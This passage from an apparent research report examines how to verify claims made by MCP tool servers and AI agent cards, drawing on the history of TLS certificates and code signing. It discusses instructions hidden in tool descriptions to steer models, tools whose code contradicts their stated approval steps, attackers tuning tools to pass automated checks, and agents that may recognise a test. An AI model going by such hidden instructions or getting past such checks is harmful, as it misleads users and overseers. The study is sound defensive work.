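*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether tool descriptions are true. The researchers extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. For each tool, their software collected the function that runs when a model calls the tool, its helper functions up to three calls deep, and any sensitive operations, such as sending data over the internet. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared this code with the tool's description.

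The model's results depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether description and code were consistent, the model missed more than half of the real mismatches in their test set. When they asked whether the two were inconsistent, it caught every mismatch, but about one in five of its warnings was false. In the final method, the model answers both questions and, if its answers conflict, reviews the reasons for each and decides.

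This method flagged 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. The researchers checked 200 flagged tools and 200 passed tools by hand. Eight of the flagged tools actually matched their descriptions, and five of the passed tools did not.

The five missed cases matter more than they seem to, because the method passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged. Leaving out tools with no usable description, it compared 17,030 tools and passed 15,123. If the error rates from the hand check hold for all of them, the totals are:

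```text
real mismatches among flagged tools:    1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,831
missed mismatches among passed tools:  15,123 ×   5/200 ≈   378

total: about 2,209 of 17,030 tools, or 13%
```

The method flagged 11.2% of the 17,030 tools, so its figures are probably somewhat too low. The correction is rough because it depends on only five missed cases.

In 35.4% of the mismatches, the description included something that the code did not do. One tool for placing orders on an exchange was described as asking for "explicit user approval before execution", but its code submitted the order immediately. This closely resembles the invoice agent's third claim. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects. Another tool was described as converting PDF files on the user's own computer, but it uploaded them to an outside service, which would be a serious problem for a company processing confidential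 invoices.

Shi and colleagues did not count how many mismatches between descriptions and code were deliberate, and motive is rarely clear from code alone. Most look careless. A developer may describe a feature and never finish it, or change the code without updating the description. On servers with several mismatched tools, about two thirds of the mismatches belonged to that server's most common type. Bad habits or copied templates explain this pattern better than separate deceptions would.

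Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, searched the source code of 14,353 registry servers for one clearly malicious practice, hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description, and found no cases. The search used fixed text patterns, so it would have missed disguised instructions, but crude attacks of this kind seem to be very rare in the registry.

An order sent without approval harms the user equally whether the developer lied or forgot, but the cause matters when choosing a requirement. A signature does little to prevent careless errors, because an honest publisher will unknowingly sign a mistaken description. Automatically comparing the description with the code each time a developer publishes a new version would catch many of these errors. This check would be weaker against an attacker, who could keep adjusting the tool until it passed. It also requires the source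 code, and the provider of a hosted server could submit one program for checking and run another.

### Unreliable security scanners

Existing security scanners are too unreliable for a catalogue to refuse every server that fails a scan. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 different MCP servers and got more than 37,000 of them running, using AI agents to repair faulty setups. The scanners they tested rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts in a sample checked by hand were correct. The scanners' results were also inconsistent with one another, so if a catalogue accepted any scanner's certificate, providers could choose the most lenient scanner.

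Kraishan's own scanner had a similar problem. Of 294 findings, 56% were correct, and accuracy varied with the type of flaw. The scanner was right 93% of the time when it reported a dependency without a fixed version, which is visible in a single line of a file. It was right only 17% of the time about command injection, a flaw that lets an outsider's text run as a command on the machine, because detecting it depends on knowing what the program later does with the text. A protocol could reasonably require an automatic check for dependencies without fixed versions, but checking for command injection would take a much better scanner or a human reviewer.

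General security scanners detect false descriptions poorly, since most are designed to find other faults. Shi and colleagues confirmed 197 mismatches by hand, and the best of the four scanners they tried flagged only 50 of them. Their own method caught 192, but the comparison favors it because they used its results to select the sample.

Kraishan found almost no correlation between the number of stars users had given a server's code and the number of problems the scanner reported, so a client cannot judge a server by its popularity either.

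### How quickly a checked claim goes out of date

Even a correct check applies only to the version checked. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed 19,099 servers in MCP's registry for 89 days, from April to July 2026. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries had changed in some way and 3.3% had a new description. By 89 days, the figures were about 19% and 7%.

The daily rate of change gives a misleading impression of how fast a check expires. On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. If each day's changes fell on servers at random, the share changed after 30 days would be:

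```text
1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 ≈ 36%
```

That is three times the measured share, because the same servers changed repeatedly. The busiest 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all changes, while three quarters never changed during the study. New servers were the least stable.

In Kraishan's data, 21% of all 21,643 servers in the registry had changed their advertised description, packages or addresses, which is close to Bharti's result. Kraishan reports a much higher figure, 51.1%, for servers with more than one published version, but most servers had published only one.

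More worryingly, 370 servers in Kraishan's data moved to a different host while keeping the same name in the registry. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but MCP does not notify clients that had already installed the server, and they could not tell a routine move from a takeover by an attacker. Hosted servers can also disappear. Afsar cites a finding from *Exposed by Design* (2026) that 41.6% of the internet-facing servers in one study were gone within three days.

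A fixed expiry date is therefore a clumsy way to keep claims current. If every verification lasted 30 days, many unchanged servers would be rechecked needlessly, while a server that changed the day after its check would keep a valid certificate for four weeks. Bharti recommends storing a hash of the text with each verdict and repeating the check when the hash changes. This would have required about 39 rechecks a day across the whole registry in the last month of the study. Bharti would also sweep the full catalogue regularly to catch new servers and any changes the hash comparison missed.

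A checker must also read the current description. Bharti's scanner had 18,543 verdicts in force, and 747 of them (4%) referred to descriptions that were no longer published. About half of those were out of date from the start because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry.

Both studies could track only what the registry records, which does not include the definitions of a server's tools. The registry's description of a server is a separate text of at most 100 characters. The provider of a hosted payment tool could therefore remove the tool's approval step without changing the registry entry, and a hash of that entry would still match.

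## The history of TLS certificates

Anyone can put up a web page under a bank's name, much as anyone can publish an agent card under a firm's. The web's main defense against this dates from the mid-1990s. TLS is a protocol that encrypts the connection between a browser and a site, and web traffic sent over it is called HTTPS. A TLS certificate ties the site's public key to its name. The history of these certificates is good evidence of what happens when software requires proof from strangers, because the records show which claim was verified, who enforced the check and who paid for it.

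### What an ordinary certificate shows

A certificate authority (CA) is an organization that browsers trust to sign certificates. For an ordinary certificate, called a domain-validated certificate, the CA checks that the applicant controls the domain. Aas, Barnes and colleagues, in *Let’s Encrypt*, describe how programs can do the whole check without human help. The researchers include founders of Let's Encrypt, a free CA, and designers of ACME, the protocol it uses. For the domain `invoices.example`, a typical exchange goes like this:

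1. The site's server registers a public key with the CA and orders a certificate for `invoices.example`.
2. The CA sends back a random token.
3. The server publishes a file containing the token at a fixed address on the site, `/.well-known/acme-challenge/` followed by the token.
4. The CA fetches that address and confirms that the right file is there.
5. The server sends the public key it wants on the certificate, and the CA signs and returns the certificate.

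A fraudster who registers `invoices-payments.example` passes this test as easily as an honest firm, because the fraudster controls that domain. The certificate doesn't establish who owns the site or whether the owner is honest.

Even this narrow check has failed. In early 2018 a researcher showed that an attacker could pass one of Let's Encrypt's tests and get a certificate for someone else's site on the same shared host. The test relied on hosting companies to stop customers from uploading certificates for domains they did not own, and many companies didn't. Let's Encrypt disabled the test and later replaced it. An attacker who can reroute the CA's internet traffic may still be able to pass the other tests.

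### How HTTPS spread

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's figures for its Chrome browser. The 2019 row comes from Aas and colleagues, who used the same Google data.

| Date | Share of Chrome page loads over HTTPS |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 30–45% |
| 2019 | 72–95% |
| About 2020 | 95–99% |
| October 2025, public sites only | Nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows, over 99% on Android and Mac |

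HTTPS use has grown little since 2020. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private sites, such as a router's settings page at 192.168.0.1. Thousands of networks use that address, so it has no single owner for a CA to verify. A protocol that required every agent to have a certificate from a public CA would face the same problem with agents inside a company's network.

Free certificates were one cause of the growth. In 2015 the five largest commercial CAs charged an average of $178 a year for a single-domain certificate and $766 for one covering all the addresses under a domain. Administrators often needed over an hour to install a certificate, and a 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates were correctly configured.

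Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015 and removed both the price and most of the work. By January 2019 it had issued 538 million certificates. It spent about $3.0 million in 2018, and corporate sponsors supplied 83% of its funding that year. It had 91 million valid certificates in January 2019, each lasting 90 days, so the cost per certificate was tiny:

```text
91 million × 365/90 ≈ 369 million certificates a year
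$3.3 million (projected 2019 budget) / 369 million ≈ $0.009
```

Sponsors, mostly technology companies, were thus paying about a cent for what site owners had been buying for $178. The one-cent estimate leaves out donated services.

Many small sites got HTTPS without their owners doing anything. About 200 hosting companies built Let's Encrypt into their services, and some, like Squarespace, turned it on for every customer. They could hardly have done this if someone had to pay for each certificate. Cloud platforms that host agents could likewise sign their customers' agent cards automatically.

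Browser makers and search engine companies also pressed site owners to adopt HTTPS. In August 2014 Google began ranking HTTPS pages slightly higher in search results, a change that at first affected fewer than 1% of searches. Browsers reserved new features for secure pages, and in 2016 Chrome stopped giving a user's location to pages loaded over HTTP. In January 2017 Chrome began labeling HTTP pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all HTTP pages.

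These pressures overlapped with the arrival of free certificates, so their separate effects are hard to measure. Aas and colleagues followed 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular. Between September 2015 and January 2019, the number without TLS fell from 62,142 to 20,362, a drop of 41,780. Only 30,229 sites had Let's Encrypt certificates at the end, so at least 11,551 of those that adopted TLS got their certificates elsewhere. Free certificates probably mattered most to small sites, while popular sites, which could afford to pay, responded more to the pressure.

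Compatibility with existing browsers was also essential. Let's Encrypt arranged for an established CA to vouch for it, so its certificates worked in nearly every browser from the first day. DANE, a rival scheme from 2012, would have let domain owners publish their own keys, but it was useless until browsers supported it. Browser makers and site owners each saw no reason to adopt it before the other did. A new kind of proof for agents could stall in the same way if it were useless until both clients and providers had adopted it.

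In October 2025 Google announced Chrome's latest and strictest measure, which would ask users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS. Google scheduled the change for April 2026 for more than a billion users with enhanced protection turned on, and for October 2026 for everyone else. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one such warning a week. Thompson and colleagues write that high HTTPS adoption made stronger measures possible. In 2015, when more than half of page loads used plain HTTP, users would have seen such warnings far more often.

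### HTTP, HTTP/2 and QUIC

In 2015, engineers standardized HTTP/2, the second major version of the protocol browsers use to request pages. They could not agree to make encryption mandatory, so the specification allows unencrypted connections. But Chrome and Firefox have only ever supported HTTP/2 over encrypted connections, so a site that wanted its faster loading in those browsers needed a TLS certificate.

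QUIC, a transport protocol standardized in 2021, uses TLS to set up every connection and has no unencrypted mode. Its designers could require TLS because no existing site depended on an unencrypted version of QUIC, and sites that did not want QUIC could keep using older protocols. The client still has to decide which CAs to trust.

Like HTTP, which can run without TLS, A2A currently lets providers leave their agent cards unsigned. A few large clients could change that by refusing unsigned cards, much as browser makers supported HTTP/2 only over TLS, or a future version of the protocol could require signatures. Either change would let clients verify who signed a card and that it hasn't been altered, but not whether its claims about the agent's behavior are true.

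### When an authority fails

A browser accepts a certificate for any site from any CA on its list, so an attacker needs to break into only one of them. In 2011 the list had about 600 CAs, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

In 2011 someone broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports the security firm Fox-IT's investigation. The intruder entered the network on 17 June and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew of and believed it had contained the problem. It had missed one for Google's domain, and an attacker used that certificate for weeks to intercept traffic between Google and about 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran.

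The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not be sure they had found them all, because the intruder had tampered with the records. Revoking the known certificates therefore wasn't enough, and browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar entirely. The company went bankrupt, but much of the harm fell on people who had never chosen it. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* describes the disruption to Dutch public services.

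An independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year, yet ENISA notes that the company had no antivirus protection, weak administrator passwords and insufficient logging. Third parties that vouch for agents would need a stronger check than a yearly audit of this kind.

ENISA also worried that some CAs were too big to fail, since removing one with a quarter of the market would break sites worldwide. Symantec, which owned several well-known certificate brands, became a test case. In March 2017, Google's Chrome team said that Symantec had wrongly issued at least 30,000 certificates. CircleID's *Google to distrust Symantec issued certificates amid misuse* (2017) reported that Symantec strongly objected. According to CIO Dive, Symantec had let several outside organizations issue certificates without proper oversight.

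In *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018), Google told site operators that from about 17 April 2018 Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and from about 16 October it would reject the rest. Companies could postpone the change on their own computers until the end of the year. Operators had to get new certificates or lose visitors, even if nothing was wrong with their existing ones.

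Most sites complied. Among those that Aas and colleagues followed, the number using certificates from Symantec or its GeoTrust and Thawte brands fell by 97% in a year, from 17,215 in January 2018 to 561. The number using DigiCert, which had bought Symantec's certificate business, rose from 7,419 to 20,811. So a browser maker could discipline even a very large CA, as long as it gave sites enough time to switch.

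### How a public log exposes a false certificate

DigiNotar's false Google certificate went unnoticed for weeks because nobody outside the company had a list of what it had issued. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, supplies that list. SSLMate's *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023) explains the steps:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA writes a "precertificate" with the same details and submits it to several logs.
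2. Each log returns a signed receipt.
3. The CA puts the receipts in the finished certificate.
4. The browser rejects the certificate if it lacks receipts from enough recognized logs.

The logs are append-only. Each log regularly signs a hash of all its entries, so outsiders who compare these hashes over time can tell whether its operator has altered or removed an old entry.

A domain's owner knows which certificates it has ordered and can search the logs for any others. In September 2015 Google found one for `google.com` that it had not requested. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) traced it to Symantec's Thawte brand. If an attacker keeps a false certificate out of the logs, it will have no receipts, and browsers that require them will reject it. Submitting the certificate to the logs leaves public evidence, though it still works until someone notices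 and acts. A small firm that neither checks the logs nor pays someone else to do so gets less protection.

*Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019) explains that browsers could not require logging of every certificate at once without breaking many sites. Chrome began in January 2015 with Extended Validation certificates, which involve stricter identity checks. According to Google's *Certificate Transparency*, it extended the requirement to all new Symantec certificates in June 2016 and to new certificates from every other CA after 30 April 2018. PortSwigger's *Researchers review CT adoption and pitfalls at this year's IEEE Symposium* quotes Emily Stark, a Chrome engineer, as saying that users hardly noticed. One likely reason is that only the CAs, a few hundred companies, had to change their systems, while most site owners went on installing certificates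 as before.

### Certifying the business behind a site

Extended Validation (EV) certificates were meant to identify the business running a site, which a domain check does not do. The CA checked the applicant's legal identity, which took days or weeks and cost more, and browsers displayed the company's name beside the web address.

The company name in an EV certificate was less informative than it seemed. One researcher registered a company called "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the payments firm and obtained a valid EV certificate for it. Another researcher got one for a company named "Identity Verified". Legitimate sites' certificates could also confuse people, as when the finance site mint.com appeared under the name of its owner, "Intuit Inc."

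*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested whether users paid attention to the name. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid it from a random 1% of users and kept showing it to a control group of the same size, with millions of users in each group. If people relied on the name, those who could no longer see it should have become more cautious.

Users behaved almost exactly the same whether or not Chrome showed the name. Both groups submitted forms on 43.5% of page visits, and they accepted Chrome's offer to fill in their card details 55.5% of the time with the name and 55.9% without it. The main difference was that users who saw the name opened the site information panel behind it on 0.25% of page loads, compared with 0.02% for those who didn't, possibly by accident. Visits fell at one of the 20 most popular EV sites, but the measurement for individual sites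 did not adjust for how much people browsed.

The researchers also showed 1,242 people a PayPal or HSBC login page. Most saw the wrong country beside the company's name, or no country. These changes did not significantly affect how comfortable people said they felt about logging in, and no more than 8% in any group mentioned the strange country code. In a separate survey, 85% of 1,180 people identified a page as Google's although its address belonged to `tinyurl.com`.

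All the researchers worked at Google, which makes Chrome, but smaller independent studies had reached similar conclusions. The field experiment tested only a site that looked right in every other way, so EV might have helped a user who was already suspicious. Safari had dropped the company name in 2018, and Chrome and Firefox removed it from the address bar in autumn 2019.

Although EV failed with human readers, the same information could still be useful to agents. The purchasing agent could read every field every time and compare the firm's registration number with the one on its contract. That would distinguish two companies called Stripe, provided the agent's company already knew which one it wanted. But the agent would learn only whom it was dealing with. EV's guidelines say that the certificate isn't meant to show that a business is trustworthy or law-abiding.

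### Valid certificates on phishing sites

As HTTPS became normal, criminals adopted it too. Aas and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate that about half of all phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, had the browser's padlock icon. In a 2019 warning that Zezschwitz quotes, the FBI told the public not to trust a site just because it showed a padlock. The certificates correctly showed that the phishers controlled their own domains, but many users took the padlock to mean more than that.

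Some critics wanted CAs to refuse certificates to dangerous sites. Let's Encrypt once checked each applicant against Google's list of unsafe sites, but later stopped. Aas and colleagues argue that a CA cannot vouch for a site's content, because content can change much faster than certificates do. A CA's only sanction is also to deny a certificate to a whole domain, which would be a drastic response to one malicious advertisement on a news site. Browsers can examine each page as it loads and block only the dangerous ones.

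The argument applies at least as strongly to agents, whose providers can change a system prompt after certification. A monitor that checks each payment is much like a browser that checks each page.

### Expiry and the 47-day limit

A certificate stops working on its expiry date even if nothing else has changed. Before Let's Encrypt, operators failed to renew about 20% of trusted certificates on time. In February 2020, an expired certificate took Microsoft Teams down for several hours.

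Automation makes expired certificates less common but does not eliminate them. In early 2019, 2.2% of popular sites using Let's Encrypt were serving expired certificates, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites.

The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, has kept shortening the maximum lifetime of TLS certificates. Its *Ballot 193* (2017) made one of the earlier cuts, and its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) added three more.

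| In force from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 60 months |
| 2015 | 39 months |
| March 2018 | 825 days |
| September 2020 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The 398-day limit shows that browser makers have more power than CAs over how long certificates can last. CAs voted down a similar proposal in 2019, and a few months later Apple announced that its devices would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days. CAs had to comply to keep their customers' sites working on iPhones. In 2025, all four browser makers and 25 CAs voted to cut the limit to 47 days, while five CAs abstained and none opposed it.

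The CA/Browser Forum gives two main reasons for shortening certificate lifetimes. First, a certificate records what was true on the day of issue, and the longer it lasts, the more likely it is that the domain has changed hands or someone has stolen the key. Second, although the CA can in principle revoke such a certificate, browsers often can't get a prompt and reliable answer about its status, whereas they can check an expiry date without contacting anyone. By 2029 CAs will also have to repeat their check of the domain if the last one is more than ten days old.

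A site will then need about eight certificates a year instead of one. This adds little work where software handles renewal, but it is a burden for anyone who still renews by hand. Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* quotes the Taiwanese certificate authority TWCA, which abstained from the vote. TWCA considered the step from 100 days to 47 too drastic and feared that some sites would give up HTTPS if they failed to automate.

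Most entries in MCP's registry rarely change, so a fixed expiry date would cause many needless checks. This hardly matters for domains, because an automatic check takes almost no effort. For agents, short lifetimes would involve far more work if a person had to review code or test behavior at each renewal.

### What carries over to agents

The comparison works well for the invoice agent's first claim, the name of its publisher. A CA can already verify the domain that serves the agent's card, at almost no cost to the provider. A public log of signed cards could also help. The publisher knows which cards it has published, so it could search the log for its own name and find an impostor's card, as Google found the certificate it had not ordered.

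Certificate rules were easier to enforce in browsers than similar rules would be among agents, because four browser makers could decide together what nearly every site must do, while many companies build their own agent clients. A browser that could not verify a site could also ask its user whether to continue. An agent working unsupervised has nobody to ask, so it must either refuse the other agent or take the risk.

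The comparison doesn't hold for the €5,000 limit. A CA can test control of a domain by choosing a token, and an applicant that publishes it has shown exactly what the certificate will state. No similar test exists for a promise about every future payment. A tester could send the agent a €6,000 invoice and see whether it asks for approval, but that would show only how it handled one invoice, and it may have recognized the test. A log of cards wouldn't help either, since a false promise and a true one would look the same in it.

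## The history of code signing

In code signing, a certificate authority issues a certificate confirming a publisher's name, the publisher signs each program with its private key, and the user's computer checks the signature before installing or running the program. Signed agent cards would work in much the same way, so the history of code signing is a fair guide to what a signing rule for agents could achieve.

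### Authenticode and the accountable publisher

In August 1996, Microsoft and the certificate authority VeriSign launched Authenticode, the signing system that Windows still uses. At the time, web pages could install ActiveX controls through Internet Explorer. Once installed, these small programs had unrestricted access to the computer, according to O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode*. Authenticode told the user who had published a control and whether anyone had altered it. A certificate cost $20 for an individual publisher and $400 for a company. By default, the browser refused unsigned controls.

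Microsoft (1996) announced that its code-signing technology would also "protect against the spread of malicious code". Microsoft's *Proposal for Authenticating Code Via the Internet* argues that accountability is "an effective deterrent to the distribution of harmful code". Publishers also had to take a pledge, which O'Reilly's *Microsoft’s Authenticode Technology* describes as a binding promise not to sign programs that contain viruses. The pledge was an early form of self-attestation, in which a supplier states that it meets a rule without providing technical proof.

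Fred McLain, a programmer in Seattle, tested the idea within weeks. He had written a control called Internet Exploder, which shut down Windows 95 and switched off the computer. By 23 August he had signed it with an individual publisher's certificate and put it online. Microsoft's *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) conceded that Authenticode does not check a program for malicious intent. It predicted that accountable publishers would increasingly offer code as trustworthy as software sold in shops, and noted that an unhappy user would at least know whom to contact.

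That was true of McLain, who didn't hide his identity. But the argument works only if the named publisher is real, can be reached with a complaint, and is the only one who controls the key. In 2001 VeriSign issued two certificates in the name of "Microsoft Corporation" to an impostor.

### Valid signatures on malware

In 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Its drivers carried valid signatures because the attackers had stolen keys from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies. Windows accepted the drivers, although the companies named in the certificates had no part in making them.

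Attackers broke into SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and put malware on its build server that swapped in a malicious source file while the server was compiling updates. SolarWinds signed these updates as usual and released them between March and June 2020, so the attackers did not need to steal a signing key. Up to 18,000 customers installed one of the updates, and nobody noticed the malicious code until December. The signatures correctly showed that SolarWinds had published the updates and that nobody had altered them afterwards. An independent rebuild from source can expose this kind of break-in, but outsiders could not do one because SolarWinds kept its source private.

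Attackers other than spies have also abused code-signing certificates. *Certified Malware*, a 2017 paper by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, examined antivirus reports on about a million signed malicious files. It identified 72 certificates whose keys attackers had probably stolen, and 27 that certificate authorities had issued to impostors of real companies. Eight publishers confirmed the abuse of their certificates, and five of them had not known about it.

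Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, collected a much larger sample of 1.33 million pieces of signed malware. About 82% had signatures that did not match the file or had the wrong format, often because the attacker had copied them from another program. Windows detects these, so the basic check for tampering works, but other software did not always perform it properly. Kim and colleagues found that an invalid signature copied from a legitimate program could hide known malware from 34 antivirus products.

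More seriously, 228,206 samples had certificates from trusted CAs. Windows treats these programs like those from any verified publisher. Attackers can steal such certificates, trick a CA into issuing them or simply buy them. In *Issued for Abuse*, Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018) studied four leading sellers on the black market, where an ordinary certificate cost $350 to $1,000 and an EV certificate $1,600 to $3,000. Those prices probably deterred casual attackers more than organized ones.

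These studies show that a valid signature is poor evidence of good behavior when the relying party has no other reason to trust the publisher. They cannot show how much malware has been prevented by code signing, because they started with signed malware.

### Why revocation is slow

A certificate authority that learns of signed malware can revoke the certificate, but revocation is harder for programs than for websites. A signed program may stay in use long after its certificate expires, so publishers add a timestamp from a trusted service to show that they signed it while the certificate was valid. Timestamped signatures can remain valid after the certificate expires, including those on malware.

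The CA therefore has to choose an effective date for the revocation. Timestamped signatures from before that date remain valid, and later ones fail. Suppose a CA issued the firm's certificate on 1 January, attackers stole the key on 1 March, and they signed malware on 10 March:

| Effective revocation date | Malware signed on 10 March | Firm's own program signed on 1 February |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Still valid | Still valid |
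| 1 March | Blocked | Still valid |
| 1 January | Blocked | Blocked |

The middle choice is best, but the CA often doesn't know when the theft happened. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon et al., 2018) found 62 certificates that had been revoked with the wrong effective date, so the signatures on 402 pieces of malware stayed valid. On average, CAs revoked a compromised certificate 171.4 days after the malware first appeared. The delay is probably partly because compromised certificates are hard to find, since the paper estimated that even a large antivirus company could see only about 36.5% of them.

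In 2026, Zhao and colleagues reported that certificate authorities (CAs) had revoked only 17.56% of the 11,797 trusted certificates used to sign malware. Of the 228,206 malware samples signed with these certificates, 91,346 (40%) still passed Microsoft's validation tool, which checks for revocation. CAs act more often on recent certificates but have neglected older ones, such as one from 2013 that was used to sign 2,089 pieces of malware. Some attackers also hold several certificates under the same or similar names, so when a CA revokes one, the others keep working.

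### Windows warnings and hardware-held keys

Windows lets users run most unsigned programs. Its main protection for downloads is SmartScreen, which checks the reputation of a program and its publisher and warns the user about unfamiliar ones. But Windows requires a trusted signature before it loads a driver, because drivers run with the highest privileges.

A reputation check adds a record of earlier use, which a signature lacks. However, an honest newcomer's first release may get the same warning as an attacker's. In 2017, when Kim and colleagues described the system, a publisher could get a good reputation at once by buying an EV certificate. Microsoft has since ended that advantage. The operator of a catalogue that ranked agents by reputation would also have to decide how to treat an honest firm with no history.

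Since June 2023, certificate authorities have also had to make sure publishers keep their signing keys in secure hardware, either a device of their own or a cloud service. This stops attackers from copying a key, but the hardware will still sign whatever an infected computer sends it. Kim and colleagues analyzed malware that inserted itself into programs while developers were compiling them. Starting from 180 developers' machines, it could reach 93,016 others.

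Storing signing keys in hardware doesn't help when a criminal obtains a certificate by deceiving the certificate authority. In October 2025 Microsoft said it had revoked more than 200 certificates that a ransomware group had used to sign fake installers for Microsoft Teams. The group had used several signing services, including Microsoft's own.

### Apple's malware scan

Apple combines signing with an inspection of the program. Since early 2020, Macs have by default blocked new apps from outside the App Store unless Apple has notarized them. The developer signs the app and uploads it to Apple, whose software scans it for known malware. If the scan finds nothing, Apple issues a ticket, which the Mac checks for when the user first opens the app. Apple can later revoke either the ticket for one version or the developer's whole certificate.

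Because Apple controls every step, it can act much faster than the CAs and antivirus companies that share this work on Windows. In August 2020 the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that Apple had notarized malware from the Shlayer family, which floods Macs with ads. Apple quickly revoked the developer's certificate, but within days the attackers were distributing new versions that Apple had also notarized. Apple acted faster than the 171-day average on Windows, but that average includes the time before anyone noticed the malware. Apple was responding to a researcher's report.

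Attackers' efforts to avoid the check suggest that it stops some malware. For years, malicious installers included instructions for overriding the warning on Macs, until Apple removed the easiest way to do so in 2024. Some malware still passes the check. In December 2025 the security company Jamf reported a notarized app that installed the MacSync password stealer. The app downloaded its malicious script only when opened, so the script was not in the file that Apple had scanned.

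Central control also means that one mistake or failure can disrupt many computers. In October 2020, HP mistakenly had Apple revoke the certificate for some older drivers, and HP printers stopped working on many Macs. A month later, Macs around the world were slow to open apps because an Apple server that checks certificates was overloaded.

Developers pay $99 a year for Apple's program, must submit every release for scanning, and depend on one company's decisions. Agents have no equivalent of Apple. A catalogue or cloud platform could scan the agents it lists, but a provider it rejected could list its agents elsewhere.

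### PGP signatures on PyPI

Open package registries are public catalogues of software components, many of them written by volunteers who could not easily pay for certificates. PyPI, the main registry for Python, let developers sign packages with PGP, a free system in which anyone can create a key and no certificate authority confirms the owner's name. Signing was optional, and hardly anyone checked the signatures. *PyPI and GPG Signatures* (Warsaw, 2016) quotes a 2016 exchange in which Donald Stufft, a PyPI maintainer, knew of only one tool that checked them. When a check failed, the tool's users often turned off checking or accepted the new key without question.

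PyPI stopped supporting PGP signatures in May 2023. Stufft (2023) reported in *Removing PGP from PyPI* that developers had uploaded about 50,000 signatures in three years, using 1,069 keys. About 30% of the keys were missing from the major public directories, and nearly half of the rest could not be used to verify signatures, for example because they had expired or weren't linked to an identity. That left 36% of the keys usable. Even if those keys had made every signature, the signatures would have covered 0.3% of the files uploaded in that period.

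### Signing rates in four registries

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compares registries with different rules and provides the best available evidence on the effects of requiring signing.

| Registry | Policy on signing | Share signed in 2023 | Valid signatures among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
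| Docker Hub (packaged applications) | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Discouraged from 2018, removed in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (AI models) | No stated policy | 0.1% | 23.9% |

The registries differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that policy alone caused the gap. But the gap is very large, and signing on PyPI fell after the registry began to discourage it. The researchers found no measurable increase in signing after widely reported events such as the SolarWinds attack.

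Requiring signatures did not guarantee that they were usable. On Maven Central, 97.1% of files were signed and 72.9% of those signatures were valid, so about 71% of files had a valid signature. Nearly all the failures came from problems with public keys, such as keys that had expired or that nobody could find. The 71% figure is somewhat low because it excludes signatures whose keys expired after the developer signed but before the study.

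Docker Hub got a perfect score because its signing tool manages the keys and doesn't let developers upload bad signatures. If A2A made signatures mandatory, its official software kits would need to do the same. Developers who started signing a package usually continued, so most of the effort is in setting it up.

### Keys that last for minutes

Sigstore, the service that Red Hat's engineers propose for signing agent cards, avoids most of these key problems by giving developers no lasting key to lose. It relies on accounts they already have. Suppose a developer releases a package through GitHub, which can build software automatically:

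1. GitHub gives the build job a login token, a short-lived signed statement of which repository and workflow it is running.
2. The job creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that names the repository and workflow and expires after about ten minutes.
4. The job signs the package's build provenance, which the registries call an attestation.
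5. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, which shows that the job signed before the certificate expired.
6. The job discards the private key.

A related system, trusted publishing, uses the same kind of login token to control who may upload. The developer tells PyPI or npm, the JavaScript registry, which repository may publish a package. The registry then accepts that repository's token instead of a long-lived password, which a thief could steal.

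PyPI has supported attestations since November 2024. The registry verifies each attestation on upload and rejects it if the check fails, which it never did with PGP signatures (PyPI, 2024). Developers who use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool get attestations automatically, according to Sigstore. Google's open-source security team and the security company Trail of Bits did the engineering, so individual developers had to do almost no extra work.

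PyPI (2025) counted more than 50,000 projects using trusted publishing at the end of that year, which made over 20% of the year's uploads. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook gave the same project count after a 2026 conference. That is far more than the 1,069 PGP keys in three years, but less than a tenth of PyPI's projects. The share of uploads is higher, which suggests that active projects adopted trusted publishing sooner. It also shifts trust from individual developers to what LWN calls a handful of providers, chiefly GitHub.

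### Package worms with valid provenance

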